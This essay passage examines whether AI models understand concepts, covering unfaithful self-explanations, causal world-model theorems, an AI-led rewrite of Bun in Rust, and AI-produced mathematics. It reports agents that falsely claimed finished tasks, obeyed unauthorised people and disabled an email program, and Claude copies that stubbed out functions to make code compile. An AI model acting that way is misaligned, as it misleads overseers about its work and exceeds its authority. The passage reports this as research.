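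Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question or two will reveal it. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A keystone is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. Otherwise, a model could answer every question correctly and still not understand the concept.

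The researchers tested for this in seven models from 2024 and early 2025, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, generate new ones and edit existing ones. Overall, the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The published classification score is 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

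| Model | Errors in classifying | Errors in generating | Errors in editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

It is unclear how much of this is specific to models. A person can define a Shakespearean sonnet but be unable to write a decent line of iambic pentameter. Some of the bias examples were posts from an online forum, and people who know the concept might disagree about whether a post shows it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples instead of a human error rate.

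They also checked whether each model contradicted itself by asking it to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it separately which of the two it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than half of the editing tasks.

A second automatic test gave different results. The models wrote new questions about concepts from a standard exam and answered them, and were also told to write slightly wrong answers. They then graded both kinds of answer, and about 31% of the grades did not match whether the answer was meant to be right or wrong. On this test, o3-mini did slightly worse than average. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every mismatch as a sign of misunderstanding, but in some cases the model may only have failed to make the answer wrong.

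The argument about exams doesn't depend on these rates, because it applies to any system whose mistakes might differ from ours. But much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates are not a good estimate of how often current models define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

### A right sum and a wrong account of it

A model can explain its own answers as well as subjects such as rhyme and physics. An explanation of an answer is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced that answer.

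In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked one such explanation against the model's actual computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised entry for 6 and 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

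When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools. Nothing in the trace corresponded to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate.

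The model's reply about carrying the 1 correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but misdescribes how the model arrived at 95. If the question is whether the model understands arithmetic, the reply is evidence that it does. The false account counts only against the claim that the model understands its own workings. Similarly, a mathematician may understand a proof even if she misremembers how she first found it.

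The model also used its actual methods outside textbook sums. The component for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 became active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year is the volume number plus 1959, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The model could use this method of addition in unfamiliar contexts, but it described a different method.

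### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often do the same. In their best-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, yet they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and no one mentioned position. When the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. Psychologists call such sincere but invented accounts confabulation.

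Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their choices, so they give whatever reason seems plausible for a choice of that kind. In other experiments, outsiders who only read about the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues think happened with the sum, since "I carried the 1" is what almost anyone would guess. Unlike the model, an adult who adds on paper does carry the 1 and can report it accurately, because she works through the steps consciously.

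Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) studied a related weakness, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films.

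The illusion of explanatory depth differs somewhat from Potemkin understanding. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could use a zip without being able to explain it, whereas the models could define a concept but sometimes failed to apply it. Writing an explanation exposes the gap in people's understanding because they run out of things to say. A language model seldom does, so the gap is more likely to appear when someone asks it to apply the concept.

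Human confabulation is therefore a good reason to doubt that one unfaithful explanation proves a lack of understanding, since the same standard would imply that the shoppers didn't understand stockings. But it isn't a reason to trust models' accounts of themselves.

### Whether self-explanations have become more faithful

Researchers used to test whether a model's explanations were faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as a mark beside one of the answers, and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. This works only if the model follows the hint, and newer models do so less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a test that still works on stronger models. It checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should.

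Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees the question and the answer, and predicts what the first would say about a slightly different patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers,

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they deliver 10 of the 30 points available, a score of 33%.

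Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Five models tried to predict each model's answer to one case from its explanation of its answer to the other. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%, but between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Explanations helped least in predicting answers to such dilemmas (a score of 6%) and most in predicting diabetes diagnoses (43%).

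These results don't show a trend over time, because Mayne and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not successive generations. In the Qwen 3 family, explanations became steadily more faithful as models got larger, but closed models showed no clear pattern. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of ability. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Models had to show how a text would need to change for them to give a different answer, and the explanation counted as faithful if the answer did change. Faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size. A mid-sized model can reasonably be expected to give more faithful explanations than a very small one, but neither study shows that this year's best models explain themselves more faithfully than last year's.

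Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself. They replaced its explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. If models were like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the other models' explanations should have been just as useful. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. *The Quine Test* (2026) compared descriptions of a model's general behaviour and found no detectable difference between those written by the model itself and those written by an observer with the same information and instructions. The two results are compatible if the advantage comes from a model's access to how it reached a particular answer, since describing its general behaviour would make little use of that access.

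An explanation can also help someone predict a model without describing what happens inside it. "I carried the 1" would lead an observer to expect correct answers to other sums, and the observer would usually be right. By Mayne and colleagues' measure, that explanation could count as faithful, although the trace shows it is false. To catch such errors, researchers have to compare explanations with the network's actual computations, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

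## What the ability to control a situation proves

People can control things they cannot explain, as a cyclist does when she keeps her balance. Control still seems to be a stricter test of understanding than prediction is, because bringing about a result requires knowing what would happen if you acted, and observation alone often doesn't reveal this.

### Why the barometer cannot stop the storm

Say that the air pressure at a harbour is low on 20% of days, that a storm follows on 70% of those days and on 5% of the others, and that the needle of a barometer always shows the pressure correctly. A sailor who sees a low needle should expect a storm with a probability of 0.7. But if a prankster pushes the needle down, the probability is the same as on any other day, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. Researchers who study causation call the prank an *intervention* and write it with the word "do":

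*P*(storm | needle low) = 0.70

*P*(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.18

Holding the needle up doesn't prevent storms either. But a sailor who has only kept a log of the needle and the weather cannot know this, because the log would look the same if a low needle caused storms. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. Observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions, although extra assumptions can sometimes supply what the observations lack.

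A language model may still be able to learn causes from text. Its training text describes experiments and explains how barometers work, so the model can learn from interventions that other people made. An agent can also intervene itself. However, a single success proves little about its understanding, since people can fix a frozen computer by restarting it without knowing why that works. The question is how wide a range of successes would guarantee that an agent has a model of what it controls.

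### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that successful control always requires a model. In one of their examples, an airport, the control tower's responses (*R*) and events in the rest of the system (*S*), such as the positions of aircraft, together determine the outcome (*Z*). They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same outcome nearly always occurs. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always gives the same response to the same event, so its behavior is a mapping from *S* to *R*.

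The proof is by contradiction. If the best regulator sometimes gave one response to an event and sometimes another, and these led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by giving one of the responses more often. But then it wasn't the best regulator. So all its responses to an event must lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator could use just one of them.

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions correspond to the system's events under the mapping. They concluded that the brain, so far as it is successful and efficient, must learn by forming models of its environment. But Richens and Everitt point out that the mapping can be trivial. If running a fan day and night is the best way to keep a cellar dry, the simplest optimal regulator leaves the fan on and contains no information about the cellar. The measure of success is also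 odd, because the outcomes at a control tower would have zero entropy if every plane crashed. Conant and Ashby allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, but considered those unnecessarily complex.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement for the original theorem that covers more cases. Whenever a system keeps conditions within some range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from sensory input. The beliefs may again be trivial, and another observer could attribute different ones. A thermostat has a model in this sense, so having a model is not enough for understanding.

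### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a more informative theorem. They describe an environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. An agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the result is. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. A tester can intervene on any variable, or choose between interventions at random with known odds. The tester tells the agent about the change.

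If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions reveal all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small, they reveal an approximate network. The errors in this network grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the odds at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a day's sailing is worth 1 in fair weather and −3 in a storm, and staying ashore is worth 0. Sailing is then the better choice only if the chance of a storm is below a quarter. The tester pushes the needle down and announces that they will also create a storm with probability *q*. The total chance of a storm is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.18, which reaches a quarter when *q* is about 0.085. A sailor who decides optimally will stop sailing at that value of *q*, and the tester can use it to calculate the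 0.18. A sailor who thought that a low needle caused storms would stay ashore even at *q* = 0.

The theorem requires an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and a task where the best decision depends on what the environment is like. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions. Most importantly, the decision must not affect the environment. This is true of the sailor, since going out to sea doesn't change the weather, but not of a pilot steering a ship. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. As it stands, the theorem is about deciding well when someone else intervenes, which is only part of what people mean by control.

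They nevertheless conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model. They contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold.

### General agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and an agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent has at least two actions, can see the whole state, and doesn't choose its actions at random.

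Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The longest sequence has *n* steps. The agent's failure rate is *δ* if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

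|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot must push a sticking door 50 times, and each push opens the door with probability *P*. The tester gives it a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a red button first and then having the door open at most *k* times, or by pressing a blue button first and then having the door open more than *k* times. The first press shows which result the robot's behaviour favours. As the tester raises *k* from 0, the robot should switch from blue to red at around the typical number of openings. If *P* is 0.3, the best possible robot switches at *k* = 15, and dividing 15 by the 50 pushes recovers *P*.

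Each push adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so *n* is 101. With a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most √[(2 × 0.3 × 0.7)/(100 × 0.9)], or about 0.07, which puts the estimate between 0.23 and 0.37. This is a worst-case bound. In the example, a robot with that failure rate would still have to switch at exactly 15, because pressing the wrong button would always take away at least 19% of its chance of success. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the error could not exceed 0.21.

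The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the error could be nearly five times as large as the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard for competence while knowing almost nothing about a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals needs no world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work, so its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, a case the main theorem doesn't cover. The models were more accurate for agents that could achieve longer goals.

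### Whether the agent grasps the model

The proof constructs the model from outside, by combining the agent's answers to many questions. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, and they decline to make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. They define a world model as any sufficiently accurate estimate of the probabilities, which is a looser requirement than an internal representation that the agent uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a 2026 paper, notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to many things, from video generators to rules for choosing actions.

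A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. Like Block's lookup machine, it would be too large to build, but the theorem sets no limit on size.

The theorem is still stronger evidence than finding a map inside a network. The taxi networks contained information about the car's position but didn't use it consistently, whereas the information here comes from successful choices. A surveyor could reconstruct much of a channel from the routes a harbour pilot takes in different conditions, even if the pilot couldn't draw a chart. On an ability-based account, the pilot understands the channel. Someone who thinks understanding requires explanation would want her to say why she turns where she does, and neither theorem implies that an agent could do that.

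The two theorems also concern different kinds of knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, a sailor could plan any voyage from a good record of how a barometer's needle and the weather change together, and would be misled only if someone tampered with the barometer. Coping with changes to the environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

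The real world is only partly observable, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the second theorem to such environments. A larger limitation is that both theorems assume the agent is competent. They show what it must contain if it succeeds across a wide enough range of goals or changes, but whether any language model does so has to be judged from its performance.

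### A program rewritten in eleven days

One of the most impressive examples comes from Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory themselves, and forgotten or repeated releases caused many leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents most such mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated the program's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, supervised by one engineer. That engineer, Sumner, who wrote the account and works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

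Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At first none of the code ran. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies fixed before turning to the tests. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did, and eventually the program passed every test on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

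The reviewing copies provide the clearest evidence of causal knowledge. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library, but Rust would have released the block before the library finished with it. The library would then have used the released memory and released it a second time. The compiler had accepted the code, but a reviewing copy, which could see only the changes and not the reasoning behind them, worked out what would happen if the program ran.

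The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check, but Rust leaves its version of that check, and any instruction inside it, out of the finished program, so one necessary step was lost. Claude had kept the form of the code but not its effect, a mistake human programmers also make when they change languages. Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, and the new version fixed 128 faults in the old one. After 2,000 repetitions of one task, the new version was using 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old one.

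### Agents that didn't know their limits

Agents did much worse in *Agents of Chaos*, a study from early 2026 by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. The six agents had email accounts, long-term memory and broad control over their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers gave them tasks and tried to make them fail.

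One agent had to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting email. It disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. Removing an email program doesn't normally delete the messages on the provider's servers, so the agent had changed what it could see and left the cause of the problem in place. Other agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, or reported completing tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

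Shapira and colleagues place the agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined tasks by itself, such as sending email or running commands. A level 3 agent would also recognise when a situation was beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The researchers found that their agents couldn't do this reliably.

An agent's ability to recognize its own limits is separate from the competence in the theorems. An agent could achieve every goal of up to 100 steps without knowing that it fails at 200. But an agent that acts in the world has to control a situation that includes its own tools and limits. If it doesn't know what its email program does, or when a task is beyond its abilities, it lacks some of the causal knowledge it needs.

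The study was designed to find failures, so it can't show how often they happen, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it used. The agents also resisted some attacks, such as requests to forge emails. One agent set up an email service by itself over several hours, comparing providers and correcting its wrong assumptions.

### Dividing the credit

Van Duijn and colleagues call the software around an agent's model its *harness*. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the Bun rewrite "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". That praise applies to the harness and its designer as well as the model.

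Sumner contributed considerably by noticing two problems and changing the instructions. Early on, the copies of Claude disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones. The copies also relied heavily on the compiler and the tests, as the 16,000 errors and 972 failing files show. An agent that can try again until a test passes needs to know less in advance than one that must succeed the first time. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system can keep checking it instead of building another. The copies could partly do this by running Bun's tests.

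But the tests and the compiler could only reveal that something was wrong. They couldn't write the Rust to fix it, and random changes would never have repaired half a million lines. Human programmers depend on tests and compilers too, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand their programs. It is fair to credit Claude with a good grasp of what most pieces of the code do. The decision that the whole program was ready to merge, however, depended on the tests and on Sumner, who checked that the tests were actually running.

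The agents in the other study had no comparable tests. Nothing in their surroundings would reliably reveal that a secret was still accessible, and some of their actions were hard to undo, whereas Sumner could discard a bad translation before anyone used it. This probably explains part of the difference between the two records, but the models also differed, so nobody can tell how much. When their agents got stuck during setup, Shapira and colleagues brought in specialised coding agents to work on the same virtual computers, and these usually did better. That result is suggestive, but they don't report a comparison with the model held constant.

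Researchers could measure the model's share more directly by giving different models the same harness, or the same model different harnesses. They could also ask a model, before it runs anything, which tests a proposed change will break and why. The model couldn't find the answer by trial and error. It would have to know the change's effects, which it wouldn't need to know to forecast the next line of code.

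## What AI's new results in mathematics show about invention

When Claude translated Bun into Rust, it had a working program to copy. An inventor has nothing to copy, so a system cannot pass a test of invention by remembering the answer, as it sometimes can when it re-creates something. Mathematics is a good subject for such a test because mathematicians keep lists of open problems, so it is usually clear what nobody had proved before, and a computer can check a finished proof step by step.

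### Results, methods, concepts and theories

Mathematicians can add new results, methods, concepts and theories to their subject, and the history of Fermat's Last Theorem contains all four. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, which was a new result. Fermat himself had proved the case *n* = 4 with a new method. He showed that any solution would lead to a smaller one, and so on forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers. The method also works on many other equations. In the 1840s, Ernst Kummer introduced a new concept, ideal numbers, which let him prove the theorem for many more values of *n*. Richard Dedekind and others later reworked the concept and built a new theory around it. This was algebraic number theory, which organised many known facts and suggested new questions.

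In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden classified creativity by how ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds something new within existing rules, as when a geometer proves a new theorem from Euclid's axioms. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, mathematicians who gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines could study geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new in history from those new only to the person who has them, such as the rediscoveries Piaget wanted from schoolchildren.

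A proof of an old conjecture is a new result by definition, but it may come from any of Boden's three kinds of creativity. The conjecture uses existing concepts, so we have to look at the proof to find out whether the solver invented any new ones.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, but it is equivalent to a limit on the error of this estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error for large *x* is always less than √*x* ln *x* / (8π). There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula gives 38,263 too many. The limit there would be about 1.1 million, and a similar limit would hold for numbers far too large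 for anyone to check.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

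The proof is based on one for a related problem. In the 1940s, André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary proof. His method limits how many points there can be by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros. If each zero counts three times, as the zero of (*x* − 2)³ does, there can be at most four different ones. The number of times a zero counts is called its multiplicity, and higher multiplicities give a tighter limit on the number of points.

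Multiplicity is hard to reproduce with whole numbers because finding it involves taking derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain would replace one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of about √*X* lifts to handle primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

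The proof was about 17 million lines long, spread over 175,187 files. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled every file and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran the proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a step is valid, and through a second, independently written kernel. Neither found an error. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

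The proof is therefore correct, but a kernel checks proofs by applying fixed rules to symbols, much like Searle in his room, so the check doesn't show whether anyone understands the proof. Alpöge released only the Lean files because he did not yet fully understand the argument himself. He knew little about some of the symmetrical functions involved, and Claude had handled much of that part.

The invention is best credited to Alpöge and Claude together. Alpöge chose the problem, noticed the simpler setting and saw what it might be analogous to. Claude contributed at least one surprising idea and most of the technical work. This is enough to credit Claude with a share in a new method, but it doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof alone.

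### A third of the best-known open problems

Other results depended less on a human partner. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. The company said that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded with roughly one in eleven. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

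A prompt can contain a lot of help, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Still, no mathematician could have guided the model through hundreds of proofs the way Alpöge guided Claude.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. How often a problem is mentioned reflects its fame more than its depth, but many capable people have already tried to solve the famous ones.

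The count is also relevant to the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single exception refutes a claim about all numbers or all shapes, and a computer can sometimes find one by brute force. Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966, a computer search that required no understanding of number theory found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

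The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers noticed that almost all the most celebrated AI results of the time were counterexamples, though he added that models could prove difficult statements too. But when djbinder looked at the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372. Some counterexamples also require a great deal of theory. One that Gowers discussed was a non-sofic group, an infinite object that nobody could find by trying numbers.

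### Retrieval, search, recombination and borrowing

A model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written, so these results could be retrieval only if the proofs already existed and experts had overlooked them. Experts do sometimes overlook proofs. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it had found the solutions in published papers. A few of the 372 results might have similar precedents, but it is not credible that all of them do, or that number theorists had missed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

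Blind search would get almost nowhere, so the models must be doing more than trying things until something works. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. With just ten options at each step, there would be 100 million possible eight-step arguments, too many to write out in 20 million tokens even at one token per step. Real proofs are much longer. The model must have rejected nearly all bad lines of argument without trying them, which is what Newell and Simon thought intelligence was for. That requires some grasp of which lines are promising.

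The models' low success rate doesn't change this. Mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they attempt, and a blind search would not have solved one problem in eleven. Lean helps a model by checking its steps, but like Bun's tests, it can only reject bad steps.

The models are better described as *recombining* known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He had several times replaced a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with an object made of layers, like the pages of a book. OpenAI's solutions used the same trick, and he called them deeply creative.

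This is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, and Sauer himself observes that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse again and again. If recombination showed a lack of understanding, most mathematicians would lack understanding too. Recombination is also hard, because ten thousand known techniques form about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them useless for a given problem. To pick the right pair, a solver has to notice that an unfamiliar problem has the structure a technique requires. A student who can do this in an exam gets credit for understanding the technique, and there is no obvious reason to judge a model differently.

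The remaining complaint is that the models borrow from people, which they certainly do. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counts 9,399 human authors in the bibliographies of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The mathematician Nestor Guillen has a more generous view of this borrowing. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in a language model's new ideas, because the model draws on what their community has worked out. He relies on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), in which Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues describe such models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, not as intelligent agents.

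Guillen is right about where the ideas come from, and ten weeks before the announcement he considered in his essay the possibility that a model would settle the Riemann hypothesis. But his argument is about credit rather than understanding. Wiles borrowed from dozens of predecessors, and they deserve to be honoured for it, but the borrowing is no reason to doubt that he understood his proof. A library also gives people access to what others have accumulated, yet no library has proved a theorem. The comparison with a technology leaves out the step from the borrowed ideas to the new one, which is where understanding would show.

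### Whether models can invent concepts and theories

There is much less evidence of new concepts and theories. Najib Idrissi, who uses language models extensively in mathematical research, reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that they are useful for finding references, counterexamples and proofs. But Idrissi has seen little sign that they can sustain theory-building or decide which results to organise a paper around. The models can write expositions in which each paragraph looks reasonable but the whole lacks direction, because they explain elementary details at length and mention the key point only in passing.

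This is one person's experience with publicly available models, from shortly before OpenAI's October release, but a detail from the Riemann proof supports it. Alpöge also generated a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which came to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with an explanation that a number other than one half must be larger or smaller than one half.

In *All the math we will not see* (2026), Alessandro Della Corte imagines someone in London in 1550 who has today's AI technology but can train it only on the mathematics of the time. He doubts that anyone would expect the result to invent C\*-algebras or set-theoretic forcing, which are ideas of the twentieth century. In his view, mathematics depends on practical needs, taste and what mathematicians agree to accept, and is not an extrapolation from its earlier state.

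The thought experiment compares one model with four centuries of work by a whole community. No mathematician of 1550 could have invented forcing either. And if mathematics depends so much on historical accident, a very inventive machine might develop different concepts that are just as good, so its failure to find ours would prove little. A more practical test would be to train a model only on text from before 1950, thirteen years before Paul Cohen introduced forcing, and see whether it could devise *any* concept that made hard problems of the time easier.

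Short of that, mathematicians can look for new concepts in the proofs that already exist. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he believes that the 372 papers contain clever new ideas, and that mathematicians who understood them could do many new things with them. If one of these ideas deserves a name and a definition, and other people start to use it, the model will have contributed a concept, even if nobody recognised it at the time. AI can already produce new results and, very probably, new methods. It is not yet known whether it can change the terms in which mathematicians think, and the lack of examples is weak evidence that it can't, because there has been so little time.

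### Proofs as a proxy for human understanding

Many mathematicians think that counting solved problems misses the point of their subject. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but hold that solving problems is only a measurable proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution almost certainly contained new insights. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until it was fit for a textbook. The signatories fear that companies racing to solve problems will produce solutions faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them, and will "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

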